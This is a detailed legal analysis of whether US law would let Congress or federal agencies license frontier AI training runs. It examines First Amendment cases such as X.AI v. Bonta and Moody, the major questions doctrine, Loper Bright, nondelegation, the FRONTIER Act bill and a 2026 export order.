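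Fletcher found evidence of the first problem in the encryption industry, where vendors had told the National Research Council that they had good reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the export regulators. An AI developer would be in the same position if it needed approval for every new model from an administration that disliked its public statements or its current model's answers to political questions.

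*Lakewood* lets a challenger attack a licensing law before applying for a license, but only if the law is closely connected to expression. The Supreme Court contrasted such laws with building permit requirements. A city could use a building permit to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but such opportunities are rare, so courts wait until someone alleges actual abuse.

A training license would regulate an industrial operation, as a building permit does. But the same few companies would return to the same agency for model after model, which is closer to the regular supervision that worried Fletcher. Even if a court treated the license like a building permit, a developer could still sue over a particular refusal that punished it for its views.

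### Writing a license to train that courts could uphold

Congress cannot remove the uncertainty about whether training is speech, but it could write a statute that had a good chance of surviving either way. Such a statute would:

- require a license for the training run itself, leaving research papers and source code alone and dealing with the release of weights separately
- use the same compute threshold for every kind of model
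- list the grounds for refusal, such as poor protection against theft of the weights, without adding a general power to refuse in the interest of national security
- forbid officials to consider the opinions a model might express or anything the developer has said in public
- set a firm deadline, perhaps 30 days, since the 90 days in the encryption rules would be three times as long as the run in the example
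- require written reasons for a refusal and quick review by a court, with the government having to prove its grounds
- leave the developer free to publish its research and criticize the agency

Some of these features would make the license less effective. Officials cannot list every dangerous ability of a model that does not exist yet, and they would struggle to prove in court that it will have one. Congress could reduce that problem by basing approval on the developer's precautions, which officials can inspect before the run begins. The deadline is harder to reconcile with safety, because if training could begin whenever the agency ran out of time, an understaffed agency would let some runs go ahead unchecked. Chicago's ordinance let officials extend their deadline once, by a fixed number of days, and an AI agency could have a similar extension for difficult applications.

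## X.AI v. Bonta and the dispute over whether AI models are speech

In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging a California law that requires developers to publicly describe their training data. Judges have barely addressed the separate question of whether a model or its output is itself speech, and scholars disagree about it. The answer would affect how closely a court scrutinized a requirement to get a license before training a model.

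### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, the law, AB 2013, has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, which are listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the datasets' size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law also covers free products and releases back to 2022, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The company in the running example would not have to post a summary, because it does not offer its model to anyone.

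xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a brief summary of its data the next day. It argued that a fuller one would compel it to speak and take its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was too vague to follow. It asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Bernal refused on March 4.

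He began with the audience. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly, instead of filing a report with officials. Under recent Ninth Circuit precedent, such a rule gets strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. Bernal thought it probably did, because the summaries help people choose between models on the market. That left two possible tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe:

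- Under *Zauderer*, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.
- Under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, the harder test for the state, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

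xAI lost largely because it offered so few facts about itself. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, so he could not tell whether it had a trade secret to lose. He also thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end, since evidence might show that the summaries help consumers little or that California demands more than it needs.

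xAI had also argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by targeting the data that goes into them. Bernal answered that nothing in the statute showed any plan to censor models because of their datasets. A licensing agency that could refuse a training run because it disliked the data would have no such answer.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern among legal experts that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and developers must comply in the meantime.

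### Rulings on chatbot output

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued Google and the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared its conversations to those with video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

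Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the lawsuit proceed. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", so the companies could argue the point again later. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* adds that she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the output. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Her analysis was tentative and does not bind other judges.

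Later rulings have not settled the matter. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs of identifiable people. A trial judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the ban during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

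In July a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). People can also be liable for defamation, so such a ruling is compatible with treating AI output as speech.

### Whose speech it might be

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer built a system that can express almost any opinion, including many its staff would reject. The user asked the question to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own speech.

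He still thinks AI output deserves some protection, because people learn from it and use it to write. Laws that burden tools for speaking get intermediate scrutiny. For laws that burden listening, he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American scholars wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. The Supreme Court required only a legitimate and bona fide reason for the refusal.

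*Kleindienst* is weak support because courts defer heavily to the government over who may enter the country. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A chatbot's answer to someone in the United States seems closer to that mail than to a visa. Salib's reading would also give officials a lot of discretion because, as he notes, the restriction in *Kleindienst* targeted a political position.

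Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued for more protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They think a developer's own rights may cover some output, but they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak. Salib disagrees with them mostly about how strong the protection should be. They would protect AI as a speech tool as fully as the internet, while he would apply no more than intermediate scrutiny.

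Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech and that the alternative is a government that decides what AI may say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that a state could, for example, require chatbots to recognize only two genders. This is the best argument for protecting output, and it does not depend on finding a human author. But it is an argument against rules about viewpoint, and many safety rules have nothing to do with viewpoint.

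These arguments concern output, so they do little to help a company that trains a model in-house. Its researchers are the only listeners, and a license to train does not restrict what they may ask a model they already have. Paradis (2024) would help the company more. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, he argues for protecting the making of a language model as well as its use. He compares a model to a compilation because the training text is speech, people choose and weight it with care, and a model that learned only from Fox News transcripts would differ starkly from one that learned from MSNBC's. He answers the objection that nobody can read the weights by noting that nobody can read a digital image file without software either.

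Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size or development of language models should face strict scrutiny. Those laws would include many compute thresholds. His conclusion goes further than his argument supports, because a compute threshold leaves a developer free to choose its training text. He also limits his claim to language models and treats a protein-folding model like any other scientific data, so the claim is weaker against a license that covers every large training run.

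### Moody and developers' choices

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main Supreme Court authority for protecting developers' choices. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it curates other people's posts under its own standards, even if an algorithm applies those standards. It did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online.

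In her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that an algorithm can carry out a person's editorial choice. She doubted whether a person makes the expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful, but she left the question open.

A developer that writes rules for how its chatbot should discuss abortion, then trains it to follow them, resembles the platform with its own standards, while one that trains on most of the public internet and accepts whatever opinions emerge resembles the owners Barrett described. Most developers do some of both. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a similar position, saying that some of what developers do is expressive. This seems the most sensible reading of *Moody*, and under it a court should ask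 which of a developer's choices a license restricts.

Lower courts are still working out how broadly *Moody* applies. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law for several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling, says it protects decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend speech.

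### A license that tests for hacking and weapons

Suppose a court decides that training gets some protection, and Congress requires a license for every run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model is for. The developer would have to secure the weights and pause the run once a week for tests. Officials could stop the run if the partly trained model can carry out serious cyberattacks or help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. In the running example, the pauses would come at about 2.4, 4.8, 7.3 and 9.7 x 10^25 operations.

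The government would ask for intermediate scrutiny under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, because the law protected the draft system's records and only incidentally restricted his protest. *O'Brien* sets four conditions:

- The law must be within the government's constitutional power. For a license, this is the commerce question again.
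- It must further an important interest, and preventing mass deaths or attacks on power grids is plainly one.
- That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The law must restrict speech no more than is essential. Courts now read this to forbid only burdens substantially greater than necessary.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how leniently courts can apply this test when national security is at stake. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent, because China's government could have used the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. The Court deferred to Congress's predictions about that risk and let Congress single out TikTok, although other companies also collect data.

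On that reasoning, Congress could license training before a catastrophe occurs, and it could start with the largest runs. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control over the app. Most frontier developers in the United States have no such owner. The threat of foreign theft is the nearest equivalent, and it is a stronger argument for security conditions than for a power to stop a run because of the model's capabilities.

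The capability tests make *O'Brien*'s third condition hard to meet. Someone has to read a model's answers to find out whether it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and that could make the license content-based. Salib argues that it does not, relying on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule for adult theaters. The rule identified theaters by the films they showed, but the city's purpose was to prevent crime nearby. Salib argues that a safety law would likewise target mass death, not an idea.

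The comparison works poorly for weapons instructions. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to apply *Renton* to a law on indecent material online because the law targeted the material's effect on viewers. Instructions for a nerve agent are likewise dangerous because of what a reader learns from them. A closer precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, including training and expert advice. The Court held that ordinary intermediate scrutiny was too lenient when the ban applied to people because of what they communicated, but it still upheld the ban, deferring considerably to the government on national security.

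The hacking test is easier to defend because it measures what a model does. Testers can give the model a mock company network and check whether it gains control of a machine, without judging anything it wrote. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by using tests like this wherever it can.

A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the threshold, the security conditions and the hacking test, and uphold all three. The test for weapons instructions might get strict scrutiny. The government's interest would surely be compelling, but a challenger could propose less restrictive means, such as letting the run finish and restricting who may use the model. This is especially plausible for an in-house model. The government would have to reply that somebody might steal the weights once they exist. Congress would be wise to provide that the rest of the license survives if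 a court strikes down the weapons test.

### A license that judges bias or persuasion

A different version of the regime might keep the threshold at 10^26 operations but let officials refuse a license if the model shows political bias or is too persuasive. The threshold would not save this version, because licensing decisions would depend on the content of the model's answers.

The political bias test would almost certainly fail if the First Amendment protects training or output at all. In *Moody*, Texas defended its social media law as a way to correct bias against conservatives, and the majority replied that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". An official who decides whether a model leans too far left or right would be doing the same. By contrast, if an employer uses a model that marks down applicants because of their race, the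 government can punish the discriminatory decision without judging anyone's opinions.

A persuasion test looks more neutral, since it could apply to arguments on every side. But the government would be restricting the model because its words persuade people, and persuasion is much of the reason for protecting speech. *TikTok* is little help here because the Court upheld the law on the data-collection ground alone, although the government had also argued that China might covertly manipulate what Americans saw on the app.

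Deception is the strongest case for a rule of this kind. Salib argues that the government may restrict false output more freely than false statements by people, because a model has no rights that an overbroad law could chill. If courts accepted that, Congress could probably regulate models that impersonate officials or run scams. A rule limited to such frauds and applied when people use the model would be much safer constitutionally than one based on a general judgment of persuasiveness before training.

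### Required safety disclosures

A licensing statute would also require developers to provide information. That raises a separate First Amendment problem, because a company's report about its model is the company's own speech even if the model is not. A court could therefore uphold the license and strike down a reporting duty attached to it.

The Ninth Circuit has become stricter about disclosure requirements. In 2019, it upheld a city's required warning about radiation from cell phones. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), it ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe other rulings that blocked requirements to report on how online services might harm children and to warn about disputed cancer risks. They suggest that judges object less to requirements to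 disclose facts than to requirements that a company give an opinion or adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

A November 2026 decision on climate reporting fits that pattern. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court temporarily blocked California from requiring companies to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The state can still require them to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy.

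An AI statute could safely require developers to disclose the number of operations in a training run, the location of the chips, the protections for the weights and the results of specified tests. A duty to publish an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because experts disagree about that chance and the developer might think the question misguided. For the same reason, California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments, is more vulnerable than AB 2013.

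Bernal applied the easier standard for commercial speech because the summaries inform people who might use a model. The company in the running example is an in-house developer with no customers to inform, so a court that followed him might apply strict scrutiny to a rule that made it publish its safety findings. Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring confidential reports to the licensing agency, limited to the facts officials need for their decision. Some objections would remain, since the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement for child-safety reports even though the attorney general could demand them privately.

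## From West Virginia v. EPA to the tariff ruling: agencies and major questions

A licensing requirement for AI training could satisfy both the commerce power and the First Amendment and still fail under the major questions doctrine, if Congress never clearly authorized an agency to impose it. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has used this kind of reasoning to stop a national ban on evictions, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. In each case, the text of an existing statute arguably covered the government's action. Anyone who wanted to license AI training without a new law would likewise have to argue that an existing statute covers it.

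### Coal plants and a broad word

The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from existing power plants to the level achievable with the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had used this provision only a handful of times since 1970, and had always based its limits on ways for a plant to run more cleanly. In 2015, its Clean Power Plan also included a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar in the "system". EPA projected that coal's share of U.S. electricity could fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. No existing coal plant could meet the resulting limits through cleaner operation alone, so owners would have to produce less electricity, invest in cleaner sources or buy emission allowances.

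The plan never took effect, but the dispute continued because an appeals court had thrown out EPA's later repeal of it. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that EPA had exceeded its authority. Chief Justice Roberts treated the question as major for several reasons. EPA had found a new power in an old, rarely used provision that Congress wrote to fill gaps. The plan would have cost billions of dollars and closed dozens of coal plants. EPA admitted that transmitting and storing electricity lay outside its traditional expertise. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected a carbon trading program of its own.

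The government relied on the word "system", which other parts of the Act use for trading programs. Roberts replied that the word alone was "an empty vessel" and fell far short of clear authorization, though he did not decide whether EPA could ever look beyond an individual plant. An AI agency would therefore probably lose if its best argument were that a general word in an old statute is broad enough to include licensing.

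### Student loans and a babysitter

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court applied the doctrine to a 2003 law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules during a national emergency. The Biden administration had cited the pandemic to cancel student debt under this law. Six justices held that the law did not allow cancellation on that scale.

Justice Barrett joined them but gave a milder account of the doctrine. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. The words "have fun" cover the trip, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far. In Barrett's view, a judge who asks for clearer permission is reading words in context, as any sensible person would. The context can also favor the babysitter, as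 when the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter or the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

Justice Gorsuch thinks this understates what the Court has been doing. He points out that children do have fun on rollercoasters, so the example depends on a rule that people with delegated authority need express permission for anything extraordinary. He would apply that rule to the executive branch to protect Congress's lawmaking power. Barrett objects that a judge should not reject the most natural reading of a statute to discipline Congress.

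The disagreement between Gorsuch and Barrett could decide a close case. Gorsuch would want specific words in the statute, while Barrett would let an agency show its authority through text, history and practice together. But an agency that wanted to license training could cite little history, because the federal government has no tradition of licensing private computation within the United States.

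### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President respond to a foreign threat after declaring an emergency. Among other things, the President may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with some exceptions. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

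The majority disagreed about the reason, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as splitting into three camps:

- **Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett** relied on the major questions doctrine. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, Roberts wrote, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits, such as a cap of 15 percent for 150 days. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century.
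- **Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson** reached the same result by ordinary reading. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the provision, which make 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue.
- **Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito** dissented. They thought the statute clearly allowed tariffs, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway.

Only three justices used the major questions doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but others also support it. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, four separate opinions embraced the doctrine, each in a different way. One was Kavanaugh's dissent, which accepts it in domestic cases. An agency defending a domestic AI license would therefore face up to six justices who require clear authorization, and three who would still ask whether the statute's ordinary meaning covered the license.

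### Foreign affairs and national security

In the tariff case, Roberts rejected the government's proposed exceptions to the major questions doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs. He relied heavily on the government's concession that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. But he accepted that Congress may intend to give the President wide discretion in many national security matters, so a case under another statute could come out differently.

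Gorsuch thinks the major questions doctrine may have less force when the President also has independent constitutional authority, such as command of the armed forces. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) turns this into a practical test of whether the President would have any power left if the statute did not apply. Kavanaugh called Gorsuch's approach "jurisprudentially chaotic" because courts have never settled which powers belong to the President independently. He had argued in a 2025 opinion that the doctrine has no role in national security cases.

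A training license would do badly on Del Terzo's test. The President has no independent power to stop an American company from running calculations in its own building. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Court barred President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Kavanaugh's foreign affairs argument would not help much, since he stressed that tariffs apply to imports and not to goods made in America. His view of national security cases would help more, but the government would still need the votes of at least two justices who did not side with him.

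IEEPA lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and the tariff ruling does not rule out using it to license model training. The Supreme Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and a license restricts a transaction in much the same way as the other actions Kagan counted. But IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. A foreign shareholder might supply the foreign interest for some developers but not for others. Del Terzo also notes that courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA because the Act exempts "informational materials". Congress then passed a law specifically addressing TikTok.

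### The 2023 reporting duty

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a better starting point, because it lets the President direct American companies for national defense. President Biden used it for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. The order's usual threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23. The cluster in the running example would pass that in about 42 minutes:

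- 10^23 / (4 x 10^19) = 2,500 seconds

The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters. It made no exception for models that a company kept to itself, so the company in the example would have had to report its run.

The legal basis for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand reports and inspect premises when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that had carried out a covered activity or planned one within six months. It never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any court had decided whether the reporting duty was lawful.

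The reporting duty would probably have survived a major questions challenge. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, the Commerce Department had already used it to survey industries, and a company that reported could still train its models. The demand for safety test results was the weakest point, because they have less to do with industrial capacity than chip counts do. The government could have answered that the military needs to know whether the models it may depend on are reliable.

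Even if the duty was lawful, it was easy to undo. One President created it by executive order, and the next ended it on his first day in office. Most of the Defense Production Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so the Act is a poor basis for a permanent regime.

### From reports to a license

An official who wanted to go further might turn to another part of the same Act, which lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The official would argue that computing time is a service, so the government may reserve it for training runs it has approved. A company without approval could not start its 29-day run, even on its own chips.

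*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, sets out four factors that the dissenters in the tariff case used to judge whether authorization was clear. Gorsuch uses much the same list but insists that it is not a complete one. Applied to this imaginary license, the factors come out as follows:

1. **Is the government using an old statute in a new way?** Yes. Congress passed the Act decades before anyone trained a frontier model, to help supply a war.
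2. **Has the executive branch claimed this power before?** No. In 2023 it asked only for information, and the AI order of June 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.
3. **Does the agency have relevant expertise?** To a fair degree. The Commerce Department surveys the chip industry and has a center that tests AI models, so it is better placed than EPA was to redesign the electricity grid.
4. **Is the wording vague or obscure?** The power to allocate is central to the Act, so it is hardly obscure. But it is very general, and it says nothing about permission to develop a product.

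Section 721 of the Act also makes the license harder to defend. It lets the President block a foreign takeover of an American company if there is credible evidence of a threat to national security and other laws are inadequate. When Congress wanted the President to be able to veto private business decisions under this Act, it granted that power explicitly and set conditions. Roberts compared IEEPA with the statutes that mention tariffs in the same way.

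The license would almost certainly fail. A narrower use of the power, such as reserving some computing time for the military during a shortage, might survive. That use is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950, but it would not let officials refuse a training run because the model might be dangerous.

### When Congress enacts the license

If Congress passed a law forbidding unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, a developer could hardly argue that the agency had invented the requirement. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the executive a power, Barrett asked in the tariff case, "who are we to get in the way?" Gorsuch denied that he was looking for magic words, and said that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff". Similarly, a statute requiring "approval before training begins" should work as well as one that uses the word "license".

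The doctrine would still matter if the agency tried to extend the statute. Suppose Congress required a license only to deploy a frontier model, and left "deploy" undefined. The agency could reasonably say that a company deploys a model when its own researchers start using it, since people in the industry speak of internal deployment. It would be much harder to argue that training a model counts as deploying it, because there is nothing to deploy until the run produces usable weights. The agency would be turning a license to release into a license to train, a change at least as basic as the one EPA attempted.

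The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, rules out both readings. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or testing the model. An agency could not use that definition to regulate the company in the running example, and would have to rely on the bill's separate powers over development and internal use.

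An agency might regulate training less directly, by refusing a release license to any model whose developer had not followed approved precautions during training. This is easier to defend, because weights stolen before release could make the release decision pointless. A developer that planned to sell access would have to comply from the start, but one that never applied for a release license could ignore the condition.

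### Who decides what the statute means

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would govern the many disputes over a licensing law that are too small for the major questions doctrine. In that case, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their herring boats, which could cost about $700 a day. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. Judges must now adopt the reading they think best, though they may learn from the agency's experience.

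Suppose the company splits its 29-day run into three stages, each using about 3.3 x 10^25 operations and starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The agency would call this one training run, while the company would call it three, each well below the threshold. Before 2024, a court might have accepted the agency's answer as reasonable. Now the judge has to decide what "training run" means, and courts in different parts of the country may disagree until the Supreme Court settles the question.

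Congress can still give an agency discretion after *Loper Bright*. If the statute says that the Secretary shall define "training run" by rule, the judge must find the limits of that authority and check that the Secretary stayed within them and gave good reasons for the definition. It does not have to be the definition the judge would have chosen. Congress can therefore restore much of the flexibility that agencies had under *Chevron*, as long as it decides in advance which terms will need it.

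### How much Congress may hand over

Even a clearly worded statute can violate the nondelegation doctrine. But since 1935 the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it refused to do so again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, schools, libraries and people with low incomes. Telecommunications companies pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the amount. The challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum. Kagan, writing for six justices, held that Congress did not need to name a figure as long as it made clear the policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The statute called for contributions "sufficient" to support the program, which ruled out raising too much as well as too little.

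On that reasoning, Congress could let an agency refuse to license a training run that would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of the theft of dangerous model weights. It might also be able to let the agency refuse licenses "in the public interest", since the Court has upheld similar wording in broadcasting, but such broad discretion would still raise First Amendment problems.

Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so a broad statute would likely draw three votes against it. Thomas's position in the tariff case does not make him more likely to uphold one. Del Terzo explains that Thomas would let Congress delegate its power over foreign commerce freely, on historical grounds. But The Volokh Conspiracy notes Thomas's suggestion that the nondelegation doctrine is as much about due process as about Congress's lawmaking role, and a ban on using one's own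 machines at home raises due process concerns much more directly than a tax on imports does.

The July FRONTIER Act would test how general a principle can be. Officials could license a private verifier only if its plan would ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard probably passes, since officials would know what to compare, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh a possible new medicine against a small chance of many deaths. In *West Virginia*, Roberts objected to EPA's claim that Congress had implicitly left it to balance "vital considerations of national policy". The FRONTIER Act would expressly delegate that kind of balancing, which answers the major questions objection but not the nondelegation one.

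### A threshold that can only go up

The same bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the 10^26 threshold by rule, along with the revenue and spending thresholds that identify large developers. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and a change cannot take effect until 180 days after the final rule.

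As a legal matter this is very safe. An official who can only release companies from the law cannot use it to take over a new field, and the criteria easily supply an intelligible principle. The policy is harder to defend. The bill tells the official to consider improvements in algorithms, but those are usually a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year. After three years:

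- 10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 x 10^25 operations

The cluster in the example could do that in less than four days. The model would be as capable as one the law covers today, but the official could respond only by asking Congress for a new number.

An official who disliked the law could also use the power to raise thresholds to exempt everybody, for example by setting the compute threshold at 10^30. The Court held in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), a decision it relied on in *West Virginia*, that a power to "modify" a filing requirement did not let an agency drop it for most of an industry. The bill's criteria should also block such a move. In practice, it would be hard to find someone with a right to sue, since the exempted developers would have no complaint.

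The bill also mistakenly refers to the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions and has no lettered subsections. The threshold is in the twelfth definition and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, so a court would almost certainly work out what Congress meant. It would still be wise to fix the reference, because a developer with a great deal of money at stake might try to exploit the error.

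### What better wording would cost

The power to raise or lower the threshold would be more useful, and Congress could make it defensible by setting a range. For example, the statute could start at 10^26 operations and let the agency move the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 according to stated criteria. Congress could also address the other objections through drafting, though each change would reduce the agency's freedom to respond to new developments.

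| Objection | Wording that would help | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Congress never clearly authorized a license to train | Forbid anyone to begin a run above the threshold without approval, "including a run for internal use only" | A new way of building dangerous models that involves no large run would fall outside the law |
| The agency has misread a technical term | Define the main terms, and let the agency define listed others by rule | The agency gets no special deference on a term that Congress forgot to list |
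| Congress handed over too much power | List the dangers and the grounds for refusing a license | Officials could not refuse a license because of a danger missing from the list |
| The agency has moved the threshold too far | Set a range, criteria and a regular review | A breakthrough that called for a threshold below 10^25 would need a new statute |
| Emergency powers have no limit | Require specific findings and set an expiry date for each order | An order could expire before the danger had passed |

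The range is probably the hardest of these to choose. If the lower limit is too high, the law will miss capable models as training methods improve. If it is too low, opponents can argue that Congress let an agency decide whether to license a few companies or a large part of the industry. Congress could reduce that problem by letting a lower threshold take effect quickly but expire after two years unless Congress enacted it. It could not let the House or the Senate cancel the change by its own vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

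## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models: licensing without a licensing statute

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models, so the department relied on its power over exports. The order covered foreign nationals inside the company as well as customers, so it bears on whether export law could control a model used only within the company.

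### From a voluntary program to a worldwide shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. The order disclaims mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. "Development" presumably includes training, so the disclaimer would cover a license to train as well as a license to release. But it only governs how one section of the order is interpreted and doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws.

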